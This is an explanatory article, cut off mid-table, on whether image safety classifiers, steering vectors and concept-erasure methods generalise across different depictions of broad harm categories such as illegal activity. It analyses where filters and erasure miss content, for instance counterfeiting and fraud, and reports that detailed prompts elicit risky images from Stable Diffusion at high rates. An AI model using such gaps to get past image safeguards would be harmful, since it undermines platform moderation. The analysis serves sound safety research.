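# Whether visual safety classifiers generalise across different depictions of one concept

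## What are visual safety classifiers and steering directions?

A visual safety classifier is a model that labels an image safe or unsafe, or assigns it to a category of harm such as violence or illegal activity. Online platforms run these classifiers on uploaded images, and companies that offer image generators run them on new images before showing them to users. A steering direction is a list of numbers that an engineer adds to an image generator's internal computation to push the picture away from an unwanted concept. Developers usually build both tools from examples, which can't show every form a concept can take.

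Suppose a classifier has learned "illegal activity" from pictures of graffiti and drug sales, and must now judge a picture of a forged banknote. A spray-painted wall, two people exchanging a small bag and a sheet of paper money look very little alike, and they belong to the same category only because each involves something illegal. The classifier will flag the banknote only if the banknote shares some feature it learned from the other pictures, and it isn't obvious that there is one.

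A depiction is one way of showing a concept in an image, including its subject, setting and style. A subtype is a named kind within a concept, as counterfeiting is within illegal activity. A concept is broad when its depictions differ greatly. *Prototype-Guided Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (Cai, Lu and colleagues, 2026) contrasts violence, which can appear as bloodshed, a gunfight or a riot, with narrow concepts such as the cartoon character Pikachu.

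### Embeddings, cosine similarity and CLIP

Most of the classifiers below do not judge pixels directly. A neural network (the encoder) first turns the image into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents it. One can picture an embedding as an arrow in a space with hundreds of dimensions. The usual way to compare two arrows a and b is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between them:

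cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

Here a · b is the sum of the products of the matching numbers in a and b. The arrows (3, 4) and (4, 3) score 24/25, or 0.96. The arrows (1, 0) and (0, 1) are at a right angle and score 0. Length doesn't affect the score, so (3, 4) and (6, 8), which point the same way, score exactly 1.

Many safety classifiers take their embeddings from CLIP, a model from OpenAI with one encoder for images and another for text. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained it on 400 million image–text pairs from the internet. Each training step compared every image in a batch of 32,768 pairs with every text in that batch. Training raised the cosine similarity between the embeddings of real pairs and lowered it for mismatched ones. As a result, the embeddings of a picture of a dog and the words "a photo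 of a dog" lie close together in one shared space.

CLIP therefore tends to place images together when people describe them in similar words. This is very useful for recognising dogs but less clearly useful for recognising illegal activity, since people who caption a picture of graffiti probably mention the wall or the colours and not the offence.

### Three kinds of classifier

The simplest classifier computes one number from the embedding z:

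score = w · z + b

The list w contains one weight for each number in z, and b is a number that shifts the threshold. A positive score means unsafe. Training adjusts w and b so that, as far as possible, examples labelled unsafe score above zero and those labelled safe score below it. Together, w and b define a flat boundary through the embedding space.

The banknote problem is easy to see in a toy embedding with three numbers, one each for spray paint, drugs and banknotes. Suppose training produces w = (1, 1, 0) and b = −0.5. Graffiti, at (1, 0, 0), scores 0.5, and so does a drug sale at (0, 1, 0). The banknote, at (0, 0, 1), scores −0.5 and is classified as safe. If no training image contained a banknote, the classifier could not have learned a useful third weight. Real embeddings are messier, which can help. Pictures of drug sales often show cash, so a classifier may learn to treat cash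 as a sign of a drug sale, though it may then also flag a picture of somebody paying for groceries in cash.

*UnsafeBench* (Qu, Shen and colleagues, 2024), a comparison of image safety classifiers, includes one of this kind, called MultiHeaded. It computes five linear scores from CLIP embeddings, one each for sexual, violent, shocking, hateful and political images, and its developers trained it on 800 generated images. NSFW_Detector, also in the comparison, uses a small neural network instead of a linear score, so its decision boundary can be curved.

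A classifier can also compare the image with text. The user writes one prompt per label, such as "a photo of a forged banknote", and CLIP's text encoder turns each prompt into an embedding. The classifier picks the label whose prompt embedding has the highest cosine similarity with the image embedding. This method needs no labelled images, but its results depend on how the prompts are worded. For example, Radford and colleagues note that "crane" could mean a bird or a building machine.

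They also point out that such a comparison is a linear classifier. With two prompts, whose embeddings are u for unsafe and s for safe, the image counts as unsafe when cos(z, u) > cos(z, s). If every embedding has length 1, this is the same as (u − s) · z > 0, which is the linear score again, with b = 0 and weights w = u − s that come from the prompt embeddings.

Q16, a widely used safety classifier, falls between the two. Schramowski, Tauchmann and Kersting (2022), in *Can Machines Help Us Answering Question 16 in Datasheets*, built it to help researchers document their image collections. It is named after a question in a standard questionnaire for dataset creators, about content that might offend, threaten or cause anxiety. They used CLIP's text encoder to embed two sentences, one saying that the image is about something positive and the other that it is about something negative. They then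 adjusted these two embeddings directly, leaving CLIP unchanged, until labelled images lay closer to the embedding that matched their label. Q16 classifies a new image by which of the two embeddings has the higher cosine similarity to the image's own embedding.

The labelled images came from the Socio-Moral Image Database, in which 2,716 people had rated pictures from morally bad to morally good. Schramowski and colleagues treated a mean rating below 2.5 as inappropriate (962 images) and one above 3.5 as a counterexample (712 images). Q16 starts from words, but after tuning, its two embeddings no longer correspond to any sentence, and it depends on examples like any other trained classifier. One embedding covers harm, discrimination, exploitation and the database's other negative concepts. Q16 also sorts images by morality rather than by legality. Qu and colleagues had to infer from the database's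 definitions which harm categories Q16 could reasonably be said to cover, and they included illegal activity.

Similarity filters, which block an image when it comes close enough to a stored reference, rest on the same arithmetic.

A guard model is a vision-language model, which reads images and text together and answers in text. Its prompt usually contains a written policy. *LlavaGuard* (Helff, Friedrich and colleagues, 2024) provides a default policy with nine harm categories, each listing what an image should not show and what it can. The model reads the image and the policy and returns a rating (safe or unsafe), a category and a short rationale. The user can edit the policy, for instance to allow cannabis in a country where it is legal. To teach the model to follow such edits, Helff and colleagues took images labelled unsafe, declared the violated category permitted, and changed the correct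 answer to safe.

Newer guard models keep this design. *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* (2026) introduces a model that also judges an image against whatever policy comes with it, so the same image can pass under one policy and fail under another. *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Moderator* (Singh, Doshi and colleagues, 2026) describes NVIDIA's model, which accepts text and, optionally, an image, an assistant's reply and a custom policy. The model can write out its reasoning before the verdict or give only the label to save time.

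If a policy lists counterfeiting, a model could flag the banknote without generalising from graffiti. It would still have to connect the word "counterfeiting" with this particular picture and tell a forged note from a genuine one, and a photograph may not show the difference. LlavaGuard and NVIDIA's model were also trained on labelled images, so they don't rely on the written policy alone.

### Precision, recall and F1

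Take 100 images, of which 20 are unsafe. A classifier flags 15, and 12 of those really are unsafe. Precision is the share of flagged images that deserve it, 12/15 or 0.80. Recall is the share of unsafe images that the classifier catches, 12/20 or 0.60. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 0.96 / 1.40 ≈ 0.69

Accuracy would be 89%, because the classifier also gets 77 of the 80 safe images right. That figure is misleadingly high for a filter that misses two in five unsafe images, so researchers usually prefer F1.

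F1 can also mislead. Suppose the 20 unsafe images consist of 12 showing graffiti or drug sales and 8 showing forged banknotes, and the classifier catches all of the first group and none of the second. Its F1 is still 0.69. A moderate weakness across all subtypes could produce the same score, so readers need recall for each subtype to tell the two cases apart. F1 also depends on the ratio of safe to unsafe images, so comparing scores across test sets takes some care. With 800 safe images instead of 80 and the same rate of false alarms, precision in this example drops to 0.29 and F1 to 0.39 for the same classifier.

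### Steering with a difference of means

As a generator works, each layer of its network produces activations, lists of numbers much like embeddings. Call one such list h. To find a steering direction, an engineer runs the model on safe examples and on unsafe ones, averages the activations of each group, and subtracts:

v = (mean of h over safe examples) − (mean of h over unsafe examples)

The resulting vector v points from unsafe towards safe. During generation, the engineer replaces h with h + αv, where α sets the strength of the shift.

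Any average difference between the two groups ends up in v. If all the unsafe prompts happened to describe night scenes, v would partly represent daylight. Researchers therefore use matched pairs. Chrabąszcz, Szymczyk and colleagues (2026), who study steering in image generators, pair a prompt about a person growing lettuce and herbs hydroponically in a kitchen with one about a hidden hydroponic room for marijuana. They keep only pairs whose prompt embeddings have a cosine similarity above 0.7. *Do Models Share Safety Representations?* (2026) likewise holds the scene as constant as possible and changes a single attribute, then averages the differences over all pairs. *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (2023), an influential paper on language models, uses hundreds of varied pairs because averaging over many pairs reduces noise in the vector.

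The same method can also be used outside safety. *SHIFT* (2026) builds vectors for visual style from pairs such as "an elephant" and "an elephant in cyberpunk style". Here the difference points towards the concept, so removing the concept means subtracting the vector.

Steering directions are closely related to linear classifiers. *When is Your LLM Steerable?* (2026) describes a variant that trains a linear classifier on the activations and uses its weights w as the steering direction. The toy example also applies to steering. If the safe average is (0, 0, 0) and the unsafe examples are half graffiti and half drug sales, then v = (−0.5, −0.5, 0). Adding any multiple of v to the banknote at (0, 0, 1) leaves its third number unchanged. Whether real generators behave this way is an empirical question that depends on how much the directions for different subtypes overlap.

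### Negative guidance

Many image generators are diffusion models. They start from random noise and clean it up in steps. At each step the network looks at the current noisy image x and predicts the noise in it, and the generator subtracts a little of that prediction. Write ε(x) for the prediction without a prompt and ε(x, c) for the prediction given a prompt c. Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, trained one network to make both predictions by randomly blanking out the prompt during training. The generator then exaggerates the difference the prompt makes:

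guided prediction = ε(x) + s · [ε(x, c) − ε(x)]

With s = 1, this is the prediction for the prompt. Larger values make images match the prompt more closely but somewhat reduce their variety.

Negative guidance adds a second text n that describes what the picture should not contain, and subtracts its effect:

guided prediction = ε(x) + s · [ε(x, c) − ε(x)] − β · [ε(x, n) − ε(x)]

Cai and colleagues use this form, and *Concept Removal Guidance* (2026) subtracts the same kind of term with its own scale. *VLM-Guided Adaptive Negative Prompting for Creative Generation* (2025) describes another common version, in which the prediction for n replaces ε(x) in the first formula. The strength of the negative prompt then depends on s and cannot be set separately.

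The network recomputes the subtracted term from the current image at every step, so negative guidance, unlike a fixed vector v, can adapt somewhat to what is in the picture. It still depends on what the network associates with the text n. *Safe Latent Diffusion* (Schramowski, Brack and colleagues, 2022), an early safety method of this kind, puts twenty terms into a single prompt, including "illegal activity, drug use, theft, vandalism". Counterfeiting is not on the list, so any protection against forged banknotes would have to come from "illegal activity". To limit damage to harmless pictures, the method corrects only those parts of the prediction where the user's prompt and the unsafe text nearly agree or where the prompt pushes further in the unsafe direction.

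To see whether steering or guidance worked, researchers usually generate many images and report the share that a detector marks as unsafe, known as the flagged rate, attack success rate or harmful rate. Cai and colleagues use Q16 as one of their detectors. If the detector cannot recognise forged banknotes, a generator that draws them freely will still have a low flagged rate.

### Three changes of depiction

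"Unlike the training examples" can mean several things, and studies do not always separate them.

Two depictions of one concept can show different subtypes, as graffiti and banknotes do. Chrabąszcz and colleagues divide illegal activity into theft and robbery, drug-related crime, explosion, environmental crime and counterfeiting. The cleanest way to test generalisation across subtypes would be to train on some of these and test on one left out.

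An image's style or medium can change while its subject stays the same, as when a photograph of a robbery becomes an oil painting of the same robbery. Qu and colleagues made such versions of unsafe photographs at six strengths and discarded any whose content had changed.

Depictions of one concept can differ in whether they were photographed or AI-generated. For their main dataset, Qu and colleagues took photographs and other web images from LAION-5B, a huge public collection, and AI-generated images from Lexica, an online gallery. Training data can lean heavily towards one source. Singh and colleagues report that 99% of the human-labelled images for NVIDIA's guard model are real photographs or text on a plain background.

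Style and source are hard to separate. A generated image can imitate a photograph, but people often ask generators for paintings or fantasy art, so a gallery of generated images differs from web photographs in style as well as source. Even the oil-painting test changes both, because an image generator made the oil versions.

Some studies train a classifier on one harm category, such as nudity, and test it on another, such as violence. This changes the concept as well as its depiction, so the results are only weak evidence about the banknote example.

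## Why does illegal activity have no single look?

Qu and colleagues took UnsafeBench's harm categories from OpenAI's 2022 content policy for its image generator, DALL·E. The policy's entry for illegal activity is "Drug use, theft, vandalism, and other illegal activities." To get more specific search terms, they used a language model, Vicuna-33b, to generate ten examples: robbery, burglary, arson, counterfeiting, graffiti, credit card fraud, child pornography, cybercrime, human smuggling and online fraud. OpenAI's entry doesn't mention graffiti or forged banknotes, which are in the category because the model generated them. The dataset has 859 images under illegal activity, of which annotators labelled 448 unsafe. The other 411 presumably turned up in the same keyword searches but looked harmless.

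Illegal activity is also partly a leftover category. UnsafeBench puts homicide and assault under violence. Drug abuse appears again under self-harm, and political graffiti under politics. When an unsafe picture fitted several categories, the annotators chose the dominant one. The offences left in illegal activity have little in common except that they fit less well elsewhere.

OpenAI has since revised its policies. In its safety report for ChatGPT Images 2.5, a later image generator, it groups test prompts under "Nonviolent & Violent Wrongdoing", which sounds even broader than illegal activity.

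Illegal activity poses two problems for an image classifier, and they need different remedies. The first is that illegal acts vary in appearance, so graffiti looks very different from a forged banknote. The second is that a picture often doesn't show what makes an act illegal. A commissioned mural and an act of vandalism can look exactly alike, because the difference is whether the owner of the wall agreed.

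### Variety, and how to measure it

Researchers call concepts such as violence, freedom and danger abstract. *Seeing the Intangible* (Martinez Pandiani and Presutti, 2023), a survey of research on classifying images by such concepts, explains that they refer to complex situations rather than single objects with clear edges. Their meaning also varies more from person to person than that of concrete concepts.

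An image can convey information at three levels. Colours, edges and textures are at the bottom, objects, people and places are in the middle, and actions, moods, symbols and abstract concepts are at the top. A picture of a burglary might contain dark blues at the bottom level and a man, a crowbar and a door at the middle one. "Burglary" belongs to the top level, and a viewer has to infer it from the rest.

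Martinez Pandiani and Presutti conclude from the research they reviewed that training on very large datasets has helped only to a limited degree. They put more weight on methods that also use mid-level features, such as recognised objects, or information from outside the image.

Kiela, Hill and colleagues proposed a simple way to express how varied a concept's pictures are. In *Improving Multi-Modal Representations Using Image Dispersion* (2014), they define image dispersion as the average cosine distance between all pairs of a concept's images. Cosine distance is 1 minus cosine similarity, so for n images with embeddings z₁ to zₙ:

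dispersion = average of [1 − cos(zᵢ, zⱼ)] over all n(n − 1)/2 pairs

Take four images of illegal activity, two of graffiti and two of drug sales. Suppose two images of the same subtype have a similarity of 0.9, and two images of different subtypes have a similarity of 0.2. Four images make six pairs. Two pairs fall within a subtype and have a distance of 0.1, and four run across subtypes and have a distance of 0.8:

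dispersion = (2 × 0.1 + 4 × 0.8) / 6 ≈ 0.57

Four pictures of Pikachu that all have a similarity of 0.9 to one another give just 0.10.

Dispersion grows as a concept takes in more subtypes, even if each subtype stays as uniform as before. With five subtypes and two images of each, 5 pairs fall within a subtype and 40 span two subtypes, so dispersion is 0.72. But the average doesn't show whether the images form groups. Four ungrouped images that all have a similarity of 0.43 to one another also have a dispersion of 0.57. The difference matters because a developer can store a typical picture for each of two tight groups, but not for scattered images.

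Kiela and colleagues computed dispersion from the first 50 Google Images results for each word. Each image's embedding was 50 numbers that counted recurring local patterns, which is simple by today's standards. Images were most uniform for shirt (0.488), bed, knife, dress and car, and most varied for ego (1.000), nonsense, memory, potential and know. These scores are best read as a ranking, since the constant in the paper's printed formula doesn't match a plain average.

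Abstract words tend to have more varied pictures than concrete words, but there are many exceptions. In a set of 100 concrete and 100 abstract words, labelling those with below-median dispersion (less varied pictures) as concrete and the rest as abstract was correct 81% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. In a second set of 200 words spanning the full range of abstractness, the rank correlation between abstractness and dispersion was 0.61.

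"Knife" is among the five most uniform words, so a classifier should recognise knives fairly easily. But knives appear in pictures of cooking as well as robbery, and plenty of robberies involve no knife.

### Do pictures of one concept lie close together?

A concept can have high dispersion even when each of its images is close to another image of the same concept. In the example above, every graffiti image is right beside another one. Tater, Schulte im Walde and Frassinelli tested for this directly in *Unveiling the mystery of visual attributes of concrete and abstract concepts* (2024) by looking at each image's nearest neighbours.

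They chose about 1,000 nouns from a list that people had rated from 1 (clearly abstract) to 5 (clearly concrete). Half scored below 2, such as equality and intention, and half scored 4.85 or more, such as banana and laundry. They built one image collection from Bing image search, with 25 images per noun, and another from Flickr, where users tag their own photographs, with up to 500 per noun. Abstract tags are rarer on Flickr, and only 151 abstract nouns reached 500 images, compared with 463 concrete ones.

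Nine sets of features described each image. Seven were fairly basic: colour, shape, texture, overall scene layout, recurring patches, detected objects and their positions. The other two were embeddings from the neural networks SimCLR and ViT (Vision Transformer). CLIP also uses a ViT as its image encoder, but this one was trained to sort images into the 1,000 categories of ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled images.

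For every image, Tater and colleagues found the most similar images in the same collection by cosine similarity and counted how many belonged to the same noun. These are the shares among the 25 nearest images, with 25 images per noun:

| Features | Bing, concrete | Bing, abstract | Flickr, concrete | Flickr, abstract |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT | 26.44% | 2.83% | 6.67% | 3.71% |
| SimCLR | 1.49% | 0.65% | 0.79% | 1.15% |
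| Detected objects | 3.19% | 2.25% | 1.03% | 1.09% |
| Shape | 1.44% | 0.48% | 0.58% | 0.68% |
| Colour | 0.96% | 0.68% | 0.95% | 1.70% |

With ViT features on Bing images, the 25 images nearest to a picture of a concrete noun included six or seven pictures of the same noun. For an abstract noun, they included fewer than one on average. That is still well above chance, since each noun had 25 of the roughly 25,000 images and a random pick would match about 0.1% of the time. Pictures of an abstract noun therefore do have something in common, but the images that look most like one of them nearly always belong to other nouns.

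Concrete concepts also vary a lot. Even in the best case, almost three quarters of the nearest images belonged to another noun. On the Flickr images, the pattern reversed for most of the simple features, with abstract nouns slightly ahead on colour, shape, texture, scene layout, patches and detected objects. These differences are all below one percentage point, and Flickr tags are noisy, so the reversal probably doesn't reveal much about abstract concepts. But it does show that the size of the gap between abstract and concrete nouns depends on the features and on where the images come from.

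ViT favoured concrete nouns in both collections. Part of its advantage may come from its training to distinguish ImageNet's categories. Direct overlap between the nouns and those categories can't explain all of it, since only 36 of the nouns exactly matched a category.

For a different task, Tater and colleagues trained classifiers to predict whether a noun was abstract or concrete from how much its images varied. A combination of basic features beat ViT on this task. Variation in colour and texture can therefore help identify a concept as abstract, even though colour and texture are nearly useless for finding other pictures of it.

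None of the nouns named a harm category, and pictures of the same noun could differ in subtype, style and setting at once. The results support a general expectation about broad concepts, but they don't measure how well a classifier would generalise from graffiti to banknotes.

### Where the variety comes from

After examining the failures, Tater and colleagues proposed five reasons why two pictures of one concept can differ. The word may have several senses, as "cone" does. The physical context may change, as when one picture shows bananas on a tree and another shows only the bananas. People may interpret the same idea differently, as they do with equality. Popular culture may add another association, so that a search for "inception" returns stills from the film. And some concepts, such as intention, have no distinctive look, so people often write the word into the picture.

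At least three of these reasons apply to illegal activity. It can happen in settings ranging from a street to a bank, and different people think of different offences first. Credit card fraud has so few visible signs that an illustrator may well rely on a caption.

Tater and colleagues checked the five reasons by showing 13 people pairs of images for 18 nouns and asking why the images in each pair differed. Participants could give more than one reason. Twelve of the 13 chose physical context for banana, and ten chose a lack of visual representation for intention. For courage, opinions split between subjective interpretation and a lack of visual representation. Overall agreement was low, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.29 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The five reasons are a useful checklist, but people don't reliably agree on which ones apply.

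In another exercise, nine people described pictures in single words. One picture, chosen to illustrate equality, showed six hands in different colours, and 27 of the 39 answers referred to the colours. This is a small piece of evidence that captions like those CLIP learned from often leave out the idea a picture illustrates.

### How newer models handle abstract concepts

Offences such as theft and arson involve visible objects and actions, so they probably lie between abstract nouns such as intention and concrete nouns such as banana. *Evaluating Textual and Visual Semantic Neighborhoods of Abstract and Concrete Concepts* (Naber, Frassinelli and Schulte im Walde, 2025) included 500 nouns from the middle of this scale, such as election and story. The study averaged the embeddings of up to 35 Bing images per noun and checked whether two networks agreed on the noun's 25 nearest neighbours.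 Agreement between pairs of image networks, including CLIP's encoder, ranged from 0.25 to 0.50 for abstract nouns, 0.36 to 0.56 for the middle group and 0.44 to 0.58 for concrete nouns, where 0 means chance and 1 means full agreement.

This measures how much networks agree, not whether the pictures look alike, and averaging removes much of the variety. Still, it suggests that the choice of encoder matters more for abstract concepts. Two filters with different encoders may miss different depictions of the same offence.

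In *Metonymic Circuits for Abstract Concept Grounding in Vision Transformers*, Ding, Ma and colleagues (2026) studied how CLIP recognises abstract concepts. They used icons, which have little distracting background. A version of CLIP ranked the correct concept first for 74.3% of their test icons. They then traced which internal features had contributed to each answer. Often these features corresponded to concrete stand-ins, such as fire and an upset face, which can lead to "angry". When an icon contained written words, CLIP tended to take a different route that amounted to reading the text.

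Ding and colleagues also tested whether the features mattered by adding strong noise to those that accounted for half of the traced contribution. This cut the probability of the correct answer to about a seventh of its original value. The same noise in randomly chosen features had almost no effect.

If CLIP handles crime in the same way, it might recognise burglary by a mask or a crowbar. A filter built on it could then easily miss a burglar in a suit with a copied key, and might flag a guest at a masked ball. This is speculation, because Ding and colleagues tested only icons and chose concepts that have conventional symbols, and photographs may work differently. Developers also can't just look up these cues in the training captions, because the features that mattered most were barely correlated with the words that appear most often beside a concept's name.

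SigLIP, another model that matches images with text, makes a milder mistake. In *Evaluating Semantic Relations in Predicting Textual Labels for Images*, Tater, Schulte Im Walde and Frassinelli tested it on 1,278 concepts and found that it often predicted a related label, such as a synonym, a broader term or a sibling term, particularly for abstract concepts. A safety filter that mistook a robbery for a burglary would still reach the right verdict, but one that mistook vandalism for street art would not.

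People disagree about abstract concepts as well. For *AbsVis* (Tater, Frassinelli and Schulte im Walde, 2025), five people each named three abstract concepts per image for 675 images. Only about 10% of these concepts came from more than one person. Two small vision-language models had a 22% overlap, though this isn't strictly comparable because each model named only three concepts per image. When people rated how well a given concept fitted an image, their agreement was just 0.19 on Fleiss' kappa (0 is chance and 1 is perfect).

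The UnsafeBench annotators reached 0.47 on the same measure across all categories. This is only moderate agreement, even though they had a written definition and chose between safe, unsafe and unusable, which is much easier than deciding what an image represents. Their disagreement limits how well any classifier can score against their labels.

### Facts outside the picture

Breaking an abstract concept into parts can make it easier for a model. In the method from *What Makes a Maze Look Like a Maze?* (2025), a language model lists simpler components of a concept, and a vision-language model looks for them in the image. This significantly improved the vision-language model's reasoning about pictures of abstract concepts.

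Theft might break down into a person, an object, the act of taking it and the owner's lack of consent. A model can detect the first three, but not the lack of consent that makes the act theft.

Across the category, whether an act is illegal can depend on facts that a picture doesn't show. A woman carrying a television out of a house may be moving out or burgling the house. Whether a young man can legally drink the beer in his hand depends on his age and the country. Growing cannabis is legal in some places and a crime in others, and the law can change after the date of the photograph. Fraud depends on what people say and intend, which is hard to show in a picture. *ACVA-Bench* (2026) compared six image generators on 150 abstract concepts and found the lowest average scores for concepts of communication, such as excuse and criticism.

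More training data can't close this gap. Suppose 100 photographs of painted walls look alike in every relevant way, but 40 show vandalism and 60 show commissioned murals. A classifier that sees only the image can't tell them apart. If it flags them all, recall is 1, precision is 0.40 and F1 is 0.57. If it flags none, it is right 60% of the time but misses every case of vandalism. Variety is an easier problem, because forged banknotes do have a look of their own that a classifier can learn from examples.

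Researchers can avoid the gap by choosing cases where the offence is visible, such as the paired prompts about growing lettuce and growing marijuana, since the plants look different. They can also simplify the rule. In *General Hazard Detection*, Ng, Lim and colleagues (2026) collected 3,006 images of traffic, construction sites and warehouses and checked them against written safety rules. They removed clauses containing words such as "except" and "unless" so that annotators and models could judge each rule consistently from visual evidence.

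This is reasonable for a rule about helmets but not for one about vandalism, because painting someone else's wall is generally illegal unless the owner agrees. Without the "unless" clause, the rule would also cover murals painted with the owner's permission.

This problem matters less for many content policies, because they concern what a picture depicts, not whether a crime took place. A still from a heist film shows a robbery even though nobody broke the law. The UnsafeBench annotators likewise compared pictures with a definition without investigating events, so their "unsafe" label reflects what a picture seems to show.

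For a generated image, there is often no fact outside the picture that settles whether the activity shown is legal. A generated wall has no owner who could have given permission, so only the image's appearance or its prompt can distinguish a mural from vandalism. The prompts "a commissioned mural" and "illegal graffiti" could produce the same image, and a filter given only the image would have to classify it the same way in both cases.

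## What do image generators draw as illegal activity, and how completely can it be removed?

An image generator prompted only with "illegal activity" has to draw a particular scene, which depends on its training data. The choice of scene affects how completely illegal activity can be removed, because developers often build the safeguard from pictures that the same generator produced. If most of those pictures show graffiti, the safeguard may work well against graffiti but do little against forged banknotes.

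Cai and colleagues examined what one generator associates with the phrase "illegal activity". They study concept erasure, which means stopping a generator from drawing something by changing its weights or intervening while it draws. They argue that earlier methods represent each concept with a single signal, which is enough for Pikachu but not for violence. In their example images, two earlier methods suppress bloodshed but still allow gunfights and riots. Their method uses 16 signals for each harmful concept.

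### How prototype-guided erasure works

The main experiments use Stable Diffusion 1.4, an open generator from 2022. For each harmful concept, Cai and colleagues prepared 400 prompts that contain the concept, each paired with a prompt that leaves it out but keeps everything else. In their example for "sexual", one prompt describes a couple in a dressing room as an artistic nude silhouette, and the other puts the couple in casual clothing with the same light and camera angle. The generator drew four images for each prompt, starting from the same random noise for both prompts in a pair, so the paired images differ in little besides the concept.

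CLIP's image encoder then turned every image into an embedding, and Cai and colleagues subtracted:

difference = z(image with the concept) − z(image without it)

They compared each of the four images on one side of a pair with each of the four on the other, which gives 16 differences per pair and 6,400 per concept.

Cai and colleagues sorted these differences into 16 groups with k-means, a standard clustering method, instead of averaging them into a single direction similar to the steering vector described earlier. K-means starts with 16 provisional centres, assigns each difference to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its group, and repeats these last two steps until the groups stop changing. The final centres are the prototypes.

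In the toy embedding from earlier, which has one number each for spray paint, drugs and banknotes, suppose half the differences are (1, 0, 0), for graffiti, and half are (0, 1, 0), for drug sales. Their average, (0.5, 0.5, 0), has a cosine similarity of only 0.71 to either group. Clustering would instead give two prototypes, each matching one group exactly.

Stable Diffusion takes text prompts, so each prototype needs a text version. Cai and colleagues started with a short sequence of random vectors in place of words, then adjusted it in 2,000 small steps to bring its CLIP text embedding as close as possible to the direction of the prototype. The resulting sequence works like a prompt.

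When a user enters a prompt, the method finds the text prototype with the highest cosine similarity to it. If the similarity exceeds a threshold, that prototype becomes the text to avoid in negative guidance. Otherwise, the generator draws the picture as usual. In the toy example, a banknote at (0, 0, 1) has a similarity of 0 to both prototypes, so the method would do nothing.

### What the sixteen prototypes contain

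To find out what the prototypes stand for, Cai and colleagues compared each one with every entry in CLIP's vocabulary and listed the closest words. They then sorted the illegal-activity prototypes into four groups:

| Group | Prototypes | Some of the closest words |
|---|---|---|
| Vandalism and graffiti | 5 | graffiti, spraying, tagging, mural, banksy |
| Illicit trade and vice | 4 | dealers, drugs, gambling, smuggling, whisky |
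| Locks and confinement | 4 | door, unlocking, chained, imprisoned, hostage |
| Criminal appearance and stolen goods | 3 | cloak, masks, anonymous, jewelry, necklace |

They also searched a set of images for those closest to some of these prototypes and found scenes of vandalism, confinement and illicit trade.

The prototype labels are partly guesswork. The highest cosine similarity in the list is 0.23, between one prototype and "graffiti". The prototype labelled as smuggling has a similarity of 0.09 to the word "smuggling", and its other close matches are fragments such as "thren" and "kilom". Cai and colleagues dismissed a prototype for "sexual" as noise when its best match was 0.07, so the smuggling label has little support.

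Even so, the list has no recognisable prototype for five of the ten example offences in UnsafeBench: arson, counterfeiting, credit card fraud, cybercrime and online fraud. The words for one prototype include "money", but alongside whisky, condoms and cigars, which suggests vice more than counterfeiting.

The method may help explain why fraud is absent, because it learns from visible differences between images with and without the concept. Graffiti changes a picture a great deal, while online fraud might add only a man at a laptop. Such differences are small and have little in common, so they are unlikely to form their own group.

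The prototypes also cover many legal subjects. One matches "streetart", "banksy" and "mural", and another matches "homeless" and "poverty" alongside "junkies" and "dealers". A prompt about a commissioned mural or a homeless shelter could therefore be close enough to a prototype to trigger negative guidance, which would push the image away from what the user asked for. Cai and colleagues measured general image quality, but they don't report testing harmless prompts that resemble these prototypes.

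### Why is there so much graffiti?

Cai and colleagues attribute the graffiti to web captions. Stable Diffusion learned from captioned images, and people online often connect graffiti with vandalism and property damage. The generator would then have learned graffiti as one of the main signs of illegal activity. This is plausible, but they give no count of captions, and many captions under pictures of graffiti probably mention only the artist or the city.

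Their prompts could also be responsible. The code that Cai and colleagues released refers to a list of "concept facets", which users edit to erase a new character or style. If the prompts for illegal activity came from a similar list, a few entries about graffiti would be enough to produce several graffiti prototypes, regardless of what the captions contain.

K-means clustering tends to place more centres where there are more examples or where the examples vary more. The five graffiti prototypes out of 16 could therefore come from fewer than 31% of the images, if those images differed widely in colour and lettering.

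A more direct test of whether graffiti is the default would be to prompt the generator many times with only the phrase "illegal activity" and count what it draws. Gong, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Reliable and Efficient Concept Erasure of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, ran a similar test with the single word "nudity". They generated 60 images with Stable Diffusion 1.4 and ran a detector for exposed body parts. It found 89 female body parts and one male, so a generator can evidently have a very narrow default for a broad concept.

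Although a generator's default is narrow, a detailed prompt can make it draw offences that have no prototype of their own. *T2I-RiskyPrompt* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested eight generators on prompts that describe the offence in visual detail. Its benchmark has 6,432 prompts in 14 subcategories, four of them for illegal activity: theft and robbery, drug crimes, illegal trade, and other illegal content, which includes counterfeiting. Vandalism has no subcategory, though it accounts for the largest group of prototypes. Stable Diffusion 1.4 produced a risky image for 74% of the drug prompts, 73% of the theft prompts, 53% of the illegal-trade prompts and 64% of the prompts for other illegal content. For Stable Diffusion 3, a newer model, all four figures were above 90%. Stable Diffusion 3 had an advantage, because Zhang and colleagues had used it and one other generator to weed out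 ineffective prompts, but the older model's results are enough to show that detailed prompts can work.

### How much do erasure methods remove?

To measure erasure, Cai and colleagues used I2P (Inappropriate Image Prompts), which Schramowski and colleagues released with Safe Latent Diffusion. I2P contains 4,703 prompts that real users wrote for Stable Diffusion. Schramowski and colleagues searched the Lexica gallery for 26 keywords and collected the prompts behind the top 250 images for each. The keywords for illegal activity were "vandalism", "illegal activity", "drug use" and "theft", with none for fraud or counterfeiting.

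Lexica's search compares the keyword with images rather than prompts, so a prompt can be in I2P without mentioning anything illegal. An automated rating tool classified only 1.5% of the prompts as toxic. I2P is therefore useful for testing whether a method can catch harmful content that the prompt doesn't name.

Cai and colleagues compared their method with several others, including these four:

- Safree leaves the generator's weights unchanged and shifts the prompt's embedding away from a region that represents unsafe terms.
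- ESD retrains the generator so that the noise it predicts for an unwanted concept resembles what it predicts for an unrelated one.
- RECE, the method of Gong and colleagues, edits the weights through which the generator reads the prompt. It then looks for embeddings that still bring the concept back and erases those too.
- TRCE, from Chen, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *TRCE*, works in two stages. It edits the same kind of weights so that a harmful prompt has the effect of a similar safe one. It then retrains the early steps of image generation to move towards safe content.

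The next table gives the share of images that Q16 flagged. The reductions are relative to unmodified Stable Diffusion 1.4.

| Method | Illegal activity | Reduction | All seven categories | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.4% | – | 35.6% | – |
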